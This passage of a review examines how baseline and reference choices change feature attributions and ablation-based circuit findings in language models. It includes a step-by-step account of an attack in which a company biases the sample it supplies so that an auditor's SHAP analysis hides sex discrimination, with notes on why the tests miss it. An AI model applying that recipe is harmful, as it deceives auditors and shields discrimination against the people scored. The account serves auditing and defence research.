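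Some changes of baseline have much less effect. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines on two image networks. With five solid-colour baselines, including black, white and the average colour, the scores that depend only on the ranking of pixels stayed within 4 percent of their average. This suggests the rankings were similar, although different rankings can produce the same score.

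Noise had a less predictable effect. Replacing the black baseline with Gaussian noise reduced the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object by three-quarters in one network but by only 2 percent in the other. A baseline that works well for one model may therefore work badly for another.

These results may not carry over to ordinary Integrated Gradients. The method Myana and colleagues tested does not multiply each contribution by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel can get credit even when the baseline is black. This probably helps explain why the choice of solid colour mattered so little.

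A large change of reference can also leave part of a feature ranking unchanged. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the same feature contributed most in both comparisons.

### A rule for choosing the baseline

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025; XAI stands for explainable AI) recommends choosing a separate baseline for each input. For a two-class network, the baseline should be a realistic input for which the network gives each class a 50 percent probability, and it should be as close as possible to the input being explained. To find candidates, the paper's algorithm repeatedly moves a point towards a random example of whichever class the network currently gives the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the prediction approaches 50 percent.

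Two baselines can give different attributions even if the network is undecided at both. Suppose a network's score is *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the network is undecided when the score is zero. For the input (3, 1), the nearest undecided point is (2, 2), and with that point as the baseline, each feature contributes 1. The network is also undecided at (0, 0), but with that baseline, *x*₁ contributes 3 and *x*₂ contributes −1.

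Morasso and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on synthetic data. The datasets included points with two or three features and 2,500 simulated brain images, each with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 carried information. In the examples they plotted, the recommended baseline gave only positive attributions, while distant or random baselines gave both positive and negative ones. They did not measure how often signs or rankings changed.

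Morasso and colleagues take the positive values as evidence that the recommended baseline is more accurate, but the rule for choosing that baseline itself tends to produce positive values. The shortest route from the boundary to the input starts in the direction that raises the score fastest, so each feature initially changes in a way that raises the score. In a linear model, this means that no contribution can be negative. Positive values also do not show whether a feature is above or below its baseline value, and Morasso and colleagues advise users to examine that difference separately.

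Their rule suits someone who wants to know how an input differs from the nearest undecided case. Other questions need other baselines. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point after changing the baseline for a network that models a simple chaotic system.

### Redrawing the background by chance

SHAP users often estimate Shapley values with a random sample of the data as the background, so the reference can change between runs without anyone intending it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and input fixed and redrew a background of 100 cases five times. In one example, a network confidently gave a loan applicant an adverse prediction. The three leading features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

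The background may not explain all of this difference, because SHAP also samples which combinations of features to evaluate, and the researchers could not fully control that sampling. The loan dataset's 16 features have 65,536 combinations, and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of them. But the two largest datasets had only 8 and 10 features, so 1,024 evaluations are enough to cover every combination. On those datasets, redrawing the background generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did.

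A larger sample should reduce this kind of variation. Hwang and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 cases. They also tried summarising the background with cluster averages. Repeated runs then agreed more closely, but the results could be far from those computed with all the training data. So an explanation can be stable even when its background poorly represents the intended population.

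### Fooling an auditor with a biased background

A company can also hide discrimination through its choice of sample. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of a model that gives, for example, women lower average scores than men. The company says that other, acceptable features explain the gap. To check, the auditor computes Shapley values for women with men as the background. Averaged over all pairs of a woman and a man, the features' contributions add up to the women's average score minus the men's. A large negative contribution from sex would show that the model uses sex directly.

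The auditor has the model's scores for everyone and can query the model. For privacy reasons, however, the company supplies full records for only a sample of each group. It prepares the samples as follows:

1. It draws the women at random.
2. For each man in its data, it computes the contribution of sex when he alone is the background. The contribution for any group of men is the average of these values.
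3. It gives more weight to men for whom the contribution is small, with a penalty for changing the distribution of men's scores. The penalty is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement of scores needed to turn one distribution into the other.
4. It tries several penalty strengths. For each, it draws 100 samples of men and runs the auditor's own statistical tests on them. It keeps the weights that make sex look least important while the tests flag fewer than 10 percent of samples.
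5. It draws a final sample with those weights and sends it to the auditor.

Every record is real and the model is unchanged. If the auditor runs SHAP on the samples, the results will match the company's.

For example, suppose the model scores men in sales 0.4 higher than otherwise identical women, but sex has no effect on scores in administration. Half of each sex works in each job, and men in sales and men in administration have the same distribution of scores because their other features differ. For each pair of a woman and a man, the contribution of sex is the average of its effect in her job and its effect in his. With a random sample of men, the average contribution across pairs is −0.2. If 90 percent of the sampled men work in administration, it shrinks to −0.12. The gap between women's and men's scores stays the same, so the total contribution of the other features changes by −0.08.

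This works because the effect of sex depends on another feature. If being a man added the same amount to every score, every man used as a baseline would produce the same contribution for sex, and choosing among them would not change the attribution.

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks on models trained on four public datasets, with 200 records in each sample. The apparent importance of the sensitive feature fell by a median of about 90 percent for race in criminal records and for age in bank-marketing data. It fell by about 50 percent for sex in census data and for the share of white residents in crime data. In one census example, sex had the most negative contribution before the attack and ranked sixth afterwards.

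The auditor used two tests on each group's scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Wald test compares averages. The tests flagged honest samples no more than 5 percent of the time, as intended, but consistently failed to detect the attack. They are weak with samples this small. At the auditor's significance level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference between two samples of 200 only if their cumulative distributions differ by at least about 16 percentage points at some point. The same tests detected an earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek on the two datasets with the most features. That attack altered the background records and could produce records of unrealistic people.

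Analysts who openly choose different baselines can all get correct results. But here the company and the auditor had agreed to use men in general as the reference, so the result from the biased sample is wrong.

An auditor could check the features as well as the scores. In the example, counting the men in each job would expose the bias without identifying anyone, although a company that expected this check could choose its sample to pass. The auditor could also pick rows at random from the list of scores and request those people's records. The company might then substitute the record of someone else with the same score, so it should deposit the full data with a third party beforehand.

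Another option is to change "female" to "male" in the women's records and query the model again. In the example, this raises the average score by 0.2, whichever men the company supplied. The check requires an honest sample of women, and changing only sex can create implausible records, such as a man listed as a wife. Laberge and colleagues did not test these measures.

Their main attack targets one feature and works only on interventional Shapley values. In a preliminary test on census data, they tried to hide sex, marital status and relationship together. The contributions of two of these features shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. An auditor who examines related features together might therefore notice manipulation that a check of sex alone would miss.

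The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a defence that restricts the data used to estimate SHAP values. In its example, the defence partly recovers the importance of a hidden racial feature, although the attacker had altered the model, not the background sample.

Random sampling would not prevent some later attacks. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), a vendor makes a protected feature look less important by changing how the data represent it, for example by grouping ages into ranges. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes attacks that shuffle the model's outputs instead.

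## Circuits re-measured with other replacement activations

An ablation replaces a component's activation to delete the information it carries. The replacement value has the same role as the baseline in feature attribution, and different values delete different information.

### Kinds of ablation

Researchers commonly use five kinds:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. It deletes everything the component contributes, including anything that is the same for every prompt.
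- **Noise ablation** adds random numbers to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, reruns the network and uses the resulting activation. It blurs the details of the prompt, but some of them may survive.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts. It deletes whatever distinguishes this prompt from the set.
- **Resample ablation** uses the activation from one other prompt, usually a counterfactual prompt, which is an altered version of the original. It deletes what differs between the two prompts and inserts information from the second.
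- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that changes the model's output least, on average over the task's prompts. It deletes whatever distinguishes those prompts from one another.

Suppose a component's activation is 12 on some prompt and 9 on the counterfactual prompt paired with it. The activation averages 10 over all the counterfactual prompts and 11 over the task's own prompts. The output is half the activation, and the component's importance is how much the output falls when we replace the activation. If we measure changes in the output by squared error, 11 is also the optimal constant to use as the replacement.

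| Ablation | Replacement value | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 10 | 1 |
| Resample from the paired prompt | 9 | 1.5 |
| Optimal constant | 11 | 0.5 |

Of the effect of 6 under zero ablation, 5 comes from the activation of 10 that is typical of counterfactual prompts, and 1 comes from how this prompt differs from them. Someone studying how a model chooses between two names would want only the 1, but the whole 6 might be relevant to how the model predicts that a name should come next.

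Zero ablation also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose we add 100 to this activation on every prompt and have the next layer subtract 50 from the output. The network's output doesn't change, but the activation's importance under zero ablation rises from 6 to 56. The other three results stay the same because their replacement values also rise by 100.

In this linear example, resampling from every counterfactual prompt would give the same average importance as mean ablation. Real networks are not linear, so suppose the output is the amount by which the activation exceeds 10, and that the activation is 8 on half the counterfactual prompts and 12 on the other half. Mean ablation then gives an importance of 2, while resampling gives an average of 1, because the importance is 2 half the time and 0 the other half.

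### The GPT-2 circuit re-measured

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. Miller and colleagues tested how much this score depends on the ablation method. They mainly studied a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect object identification in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The counterfactual prompts use the same 15 sentence templates with three different names, so no name appears twice and there is no correct answer.

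Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers kept only the circuit intact and measured how much higher the correct name's logit was than the other name's, as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit gives the correct name a larger lead than the full model does, and a negative score means that the wrong name has the higher logit.

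Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its mean over about seven counterfactual prompts per template and obtained 87 percent. Miller and colleagues then varied the test.

| Change to the test | Does it change the reference? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled values instead of means | Yes | Lower |
| More prompts in the average | Yes | Higher |
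| Ablating connections instead of components | No | Much higher |
| Ablating at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | No | Lower |
| Computing a percentage for each prompt, then averaging | No | Much higher |

Resampling is like averaging over a single prompt, so the two effects of the reference are in the same direction, with lower scores when the replacement values kept more of particular other prompts. The difference between means and resampled values was statistically clear when the researchers ablated components but not when they ablated connections. This does not show that the effect differs between components and connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who compared resample, zero and mean ablation on a grammar task, warn that a result that is significant under one procedure and not under another is no evidence that the procedures differ in effect. Their direct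 comparison found no difference that survived correction for multiple testing, but zero and mean ablation left little signal to measure, so they could have missed a real difference.

The largest changes in the GPT-2 scores came from what was ablated and had little to do with the reference. Ablating a component replaces its output for every later component, while ablating a connection replaces it for only one. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating components. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well over 100 percent. This version of the test fits the original claim best, but it also cuts more of the network, probably including some connections that favoured the wrong name.

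The score is a ratio, so it matters whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose that on two prompts the correct name leads by 4 and 1 in the full model, and by 3 and 1.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 90 percent, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 150, gives 112.5 percent. If the full model's lead on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage for that prompt can be enormous. Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands.

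They take the wide spread between prompts as a sign that the circuit matches the model only on average, with overshoots balancing undershoots. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that extreme scores are largely harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to occur where the full model's behaviour is weak, so dividing by it inflates small errors. That explains the outliers better than it explains the ordinary spread, which was as wide as 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts.

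Miller and colleagues also retested two other circuits. One belongs to a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. When they ablated its connections, it scored much better with means than with resampled values. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With resampled values it is never right, because the paired prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0 percent with resampled values, so information from the paired prompt determined its answers. This does not refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, since they wanted only to locate where the model recalls the sport.

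Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, and they support this with tiny models whose true workings they know. In their view, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and asks how the model picks the right name.

### Variation from other sources

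Two circuits found with different references may differ for reasons other than the reference. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) examined ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards through a network and drops each connection whose replacement barely affects the output. ACDC found substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer changed. To measure how a reference affects discovery, researchers therefore need to know how much circuits vary when the reference stays fixed.

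Some comparisons change other settings along with the reference, so they do not isolate its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a case in which two versions of a circuit-discovery method found almost entirely different circuits for a number-comparison task in a Llama model. The circuits' Jaccard similarity, the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either circuit, was 0.086. The two versions used different replacement values, but they also combined scores across prompts differently.

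*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, gives a starker contrast. A circuit with 371 of a model's 528 components scored a perfect 1.00 in a patching test, but only 0.35 when everything outside it was set to zero. A circuit of individual neurons, found by a simpler method, fell from 0.89 to −0.35. The correct answer led by 1.69 in the full model but trailed by 0.57 with everything outside this circuit set to zero. The patching and zero-ablation scores come from separate tests, so the replacement value may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who saw only the patching score would think the circuit sufficient on its own.

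### Six tasks under zero and mean ablation

Some conclusions change little when the replacement value changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they set it to zero and compared the fall in accuracy on that task with the fall on the same task when they ablated other tasks' circuits.

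Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. With the paper's main discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

The researchers then repeated the tests with each component's average activation over the counterfactual prompts. The differences became 1.6 and 36.1 points, so the conclusion held. For circuits of whole components, the falls in accuracy under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 for those found by the main discovery method and 0.80 for those found by another. In two Llama models, however, neuron circuits found by the second method looked less necessary under mean ablation. The extra damage from ablating them, compared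 with ablating random neurons, fell from 0.49 and 0.48 of the model's normal accuracy to 0.36 and 0.39.

These results may be stable because they compare circuits ablated in the same way, so a change that affects all of them equally cancels out. Li and Subramani also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network running. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and ablated the rest, so the reference supplied most of the activations and probably had more influence on the score.

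The circuits depended heavily on the discovery method. The main method, EAP-IG, uses Integrated Gradients to estimate the effect of patching, with the counterfactual prompt as the baseline. The other, relevance patching, computes the gradients differently. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Both methods used the same counterfactual prompts, so the reference cannot explain this disagreement.

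### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that there is a principled choice of replacement value. They define a component's importance by how well the model could have done the task without it. A replacement can harm the output by deletion, which removes information that later components need, or by spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Li and Janson want to measure only the harm from deletion. As an example of spoofing in indirect object identification, a resampled activation might carry a signal for "Gary" into a sentence about John and Mary. The model may then treat the sentence as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

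Let *M*(*X*) be the model's output on a prompt *X*, and *M*(*X*; *a*) its output with the component fixed at *a*. The optimal constant is

*a*\* = argmin over *a* of E[*L*(*M*(*X*; *a*), *M*(*X*))],

where the loss *L* measures how far the ablated output is from the original and E averages over the task's prompts. There is no general formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

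Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt, including zero, the mean, and values resampled from random prompts, can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant. The average loss of a random value is the average of the losses of the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since the optimal constant also contains no information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss of the other methods to spoofing.

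They then compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2. For the median component, the table gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each other method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from paired counterfactual prompts.

| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
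|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample from the same task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

In the table, resampling appears to increase the loss nearly twice as much as mean ablation does. In a linear network with squared error, the increase would be exactly twice as large, because the replacement varies as much as the original activation does. Much of a component's apparent importance under resampling may therefore come from the randomness of the replacement.

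The theorem nearly restates the definition, since the best constant is at least as good as any other. It makes optimal ablation the right choice only for someone who wants to know the best the model could do without the component. The agreement with paired prompts is weaker support than it looks, because Li and Janson criticise paired prompts too. Designing them takes judgement, the two prompts usually have to match token by token, and some tasks may have no suitable pairs. A paired prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so its activations can carry information that the ablation should have deleted.

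Optimal ablation needs no designed pairs, but it still has a reference distribution, the set of prompts that defines the task. Suppose the answer is "Mary" in 90 percent of the prompts. The best constant for a component that carries the answer will favour Mary, and the ablated model could still be right 90 percent of the time. If the answers were split evenly between two names, it would be right half the time. The component does the same job in both cases but looks less important in the first. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every value the component could take might convey something to the rest of the network.

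### Mean ablation or paired prompts

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, preferred mean activations to activations from paired prompts for a different reason. They trained language models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task, fixing every activation outside it at its mean over the training data.

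One task is to predict whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the program created the variable as a set or as a string. The model copies the name to the place where the program creates the variable, and later uses it to look up the type. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the line that creates the variable, so they share its name. With paired patching, every replacement activation still contains the right name, so the components that copy it look unnecessary and the circuit leaves them out.

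Replacing an activation with its mean over the training data removes the name. It also removes information shared by every prompt in the task, such as that a variable's name has just appeared. In the earlier numerical example, the mean over counterfactual prompts was 10 and the importance was 1. If the same activation averages 3 over ordinary text, using that mean instead gives an importance of 4.5. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which prompts were averaged.

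In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with paired patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying when they inspected them. They concede that replacing each excluded activation with random values from the training data would be a stricter test than using the mean, and that this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. They defend the mean by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so using the mean is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself ruins performance on the task.

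Their argument against paired patching, though, applies only to those particular pairs. Patching in activations from a counterfactual prompt with a different variable name would have removed the name too.

### The design of counterfactual prompts

In multiple-choice questions, the choice of counterfactual prompt can affect which circuit patching finds. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. Its counterfactual prompt keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so patching picks out connections that relate the question to the options. An earlier benchmark kept the question and changed the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that circuits found that way mainly match labels to options and reveal little about how the model recalls facts. They do not run both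 designs on the same questions to test this, but it follows from what each pair of prompts has in common.

The counterfactual prompt also sets the zero point of the usual faithfulness score:

(circuit's result − counterfactual result) / (full model's result − counterfactual result).

In one example from Wu and Barez, the model gave the correct option a probability lead of 0.96 on the real question and 0.53 on the counterfactual prompt, so it favoured the right letter even without the question. The circuit's lead was −0.13, which gave it a score of −1.57. If the model's lead on the counterfactual prompt had been zero, the same circuit lead would have scored about −0.14. Wu and Barez propose a score that always lies between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the counterfactual prompt because it also divides by the gap between the model's leads on the two prompts.

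They also compared circuits found from different versions of one sentence in the task of identifying the indirect object. One circuit came from the original sentence, five came from variants and one was averaged over 1,000 sentences. Each of the seven had about 500 connections, but they shared only 66. Wu and colleagues found a sharper division on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, and doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for a task with countless phrasings.

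Bayat Makou and colleagues are more optimistic. On the same kind of task, they found circuits under five input conditions and kept the connections that appeared in at least three. These shared cores had 28 to 367 connections and recovered, on average, 99.6 to 103.8 percent of the accuracy of the circuits found for each condition. Connections common to all five did much worse. Requiring connections to appear in all five conditions may therefore make circuits look more different than they are, although a shared core could not reconcile template groups whose circuits have almost nothing in common.

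All three studies changed the original prompts as well as the counterfactual ones, so they cannot separate the effect of the reference from real differences in how the model handles different sentences. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the counterfactual prompts. It studied protein language models, which predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of a protein's sequence. When a segment occurs twice, the model can fill a gap in one copy by looking at the other. The researchers altered the intact copy in four ways: they replaced every amino acid with a similar one, replaced half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffled the segment, or masked it completely.

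For proteins whose two copies differed slightly, replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits that reached 85 percent faithfulness. The other methods' circuits contained most of the same components plus extra ones. Circuits found with one kind of counterfactual were comparably faithful when tested with another. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affected circuit size more than the mechanism revealed.

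All four alterations delete the same crucial fact, the identity of the amino acid at the matching position. Replacing a question deletes different facts from relabelling its options, so there is no reason to expect those two designs to find the same circuit. The protein study also used only sequences where the counterfactual changed the model's prediction, which excluded cases where an alteration had failed to remove the information.

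The results for individual neurons depended somewhat more on the choice of replacement activations. Shuffling recovered 83 percent of the neurons that the similar-amino-acid method had found, and 73.5 percent of the neurons that the researchers had matched to biological concepts, such as groups of similar amino acids.

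## Tests on systems whose true workings are known

When two reference distributions give different circuits for GPT-2, researchers cannot check either circuit against the real mechanism, because nobody knows it. If a method gives a surprising result on a system whose mechanism is known, they can find out whether the result is wrong or correctly answers a different question.

### Two correct circuits for one program

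Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network carries out the program exactly, so researchers know what each part does. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used two Tracr models to test three circuit-discovery algorithms, including ACDC. One model reverses a list. The other, X-Proportion, outputs the fraction of characters up to each position that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x produces 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

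When replacement activations came from other inputs, none of the algorithms fully recovered the known circuits, and ACDC did poorly on both models. When the replacements were zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. This looks like evidence that zero ablation identifies the true circuits and that resampling misses part of them.

Miller and colleagues found another explanation in the X-Proportion program. An attention head averages over the characters so far, which requires the position of each character. It gets the positions from a direct connection to the input, and the model uses no other information from that connection. Because the positions are the same in every input, replacing the connection's activation with its value from another input doesn't affect the calculation. Replacing it with zero removes the positions and breaks the calculation.

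Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether we want everything the calculation needs or only the parts that handle differences between inputs. Conmy and colleagues defined the true circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, but their algorithms searched by resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling too, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly in both models. Miller and colleagues also modified two of the algorithms to score connections instead of whole components, but they judged the same modified algorithms against both definitions.

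The perfect score follows partly from the test's design, since an algorithm that resamples should find the connections that matter under resampling, but it does show that the algorithms were working. The mismatch may not explain all of the original low scores. Conmy and colleagues report that they randomised the positions in their altered inputs because they otherwise recovered none of the components that depend on position alone. That change should have exposed the disputed connection.

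Zeros are not better in general either. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the four-layer model that completes Python documentation, using both kinds of replacement at the same setting. With counterfactual prompts, ACDC kept 98 connections and the correct answer led by 0.32, whereas with zeros it kept 177 and the correct answer trailed by 2.9.

### A reference inside the known circuit

Compiled models differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they patched a step of the intended algorithm and the matching part of the network, and adjusted the network until both gave the same output. They also patched components outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the output.

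When Gupta and colleagues tested the finished models with mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output. With zero ablation, some components outside it did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable.

A more specific explanation is that the training penalty compares only activations from different inputs, so a component outside the circuit can still add the same constant to every output. The "known" circuit is therefore correct for resampling, which preserves that constant, but not necessarily for zero ablation, which removes it, as in X-Proportion.

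### Activations the model never has

A replacement activation can also mislead by putting the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is hard to avoid when researchers patch some coordinates of an activation and leave the rest. Suppose activations have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

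They also measured three common interventions on trained models:

- adding the average difference between two classes of activation;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features;
- swapping a part of the activation chosen by distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap in order to change the answer.

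All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. The measurements compare whole distributions, so we cannot tell from them what share of individual interventions did this.

An intervention that moves activations outside their natural distribution is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer depends only on the sum of two activations, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 has no effect. Interventions are harmful when they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

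Grant and colleagues give an example in which four activations (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) feed three units, and the network chooses class A if the units' total is positive. The third unit outputs *a* + *b* − *c* − *d* when that is positive and zero otherwise. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
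|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce class A, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The result supports the claim that adding this vector makes the network output A, but not that the network ordinarily recognises A this way.

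Grant and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from natural activations to the alignment search in a 7-billion-parameter language model. A small penalty reduced the distance without making the interventions less successful. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and they leave open how to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made that question testable by planting hidden pathways, 24 units at a time, in four pretrained language models ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit stays off until its input activations go further in some direction than they do on any benchmark prompt. The models' decisions on those prompts therefore stay the same, but an intervention can switch the units on.

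Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing a singular or plural verb, and choosing "he" or "she". After each intervention that produced the intended answer, they switched the pathways off. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Some pathways were visible in individual neurons because they consisted of new units or pushed existing neurons (one in some cases, 64 in others) outside their usual range. Others spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unusual.

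Liu and Chen then compared ways of detecting the misleading successes. Two methods measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones, one by the distance to the nearest natural example and the other by the Mahalanobis distance. Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards combinations that occur naturally.

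Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a misleading success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways within usual ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural example | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Limiting later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
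| Restoring natural combinations, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The nearest-example detector often did worse than chance because misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while a genuine change of answer often requires a larger one.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels a patch harmful if it has a large effect and lies far from normal activations, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance. Liu and Chen did not test reward models or this exact rule, but their results give little reason to trust the distance on its own.

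The high scores for limiting later neurons should also be discounted somewhat. For newly added units, the test does nearly the same thing as switching the pathway off, and Liu and Chen used switching the pathway off to define a misleading success. They regard pathways that stay within usual ranges as the informative case, and no detector worked on those across every model and task. The test also has its own reference distribution, because its usual ranges come from the same templated prompts that the researchers intervened on. Some individual scores are also unstable. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed a detector's score by 0.21.

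Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially likely to find hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when visible pathways were present, 81 to 100 percent of the successes from distributed alignment search relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty worked much less well when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions that carried the genuine signal. When visible pathways were present, most of the remaining successes on that task still came from them.

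### Explanations checked against equations

Known equations allow a similar test of feature attribution. The Lorenz-63 system consists of three equations that describe a simplified, chaotic flow of air or liquid. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports a network trained to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly. The researchers calculated from the equations how the future state depends on the present one, and used this to construct a correct answer for each of three questions:

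- **Sensitivity:** how fast does the forecast change as one variable changes?
- **Attribution with an implicit baseline:** what is that rate multiplied by the variable's value? This treats zero as the baseline without asking the user to choose it.
- **Attribution with an explicit baseline:** what does each variable contribute along the straight line from a chosen state, here the average one?

Explanation methods agreed well with the answer to the question they address and poorly with the answers to other questions. With one method excluded, the sizes of their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs of the scores differed less, agreeing in at least 90 percent of matched cases and in 65 to 76 percent of mismatched ones. As with the Tracr circuits, a correct explanation can look wrong when researchers compare it with the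 answer to a different question.

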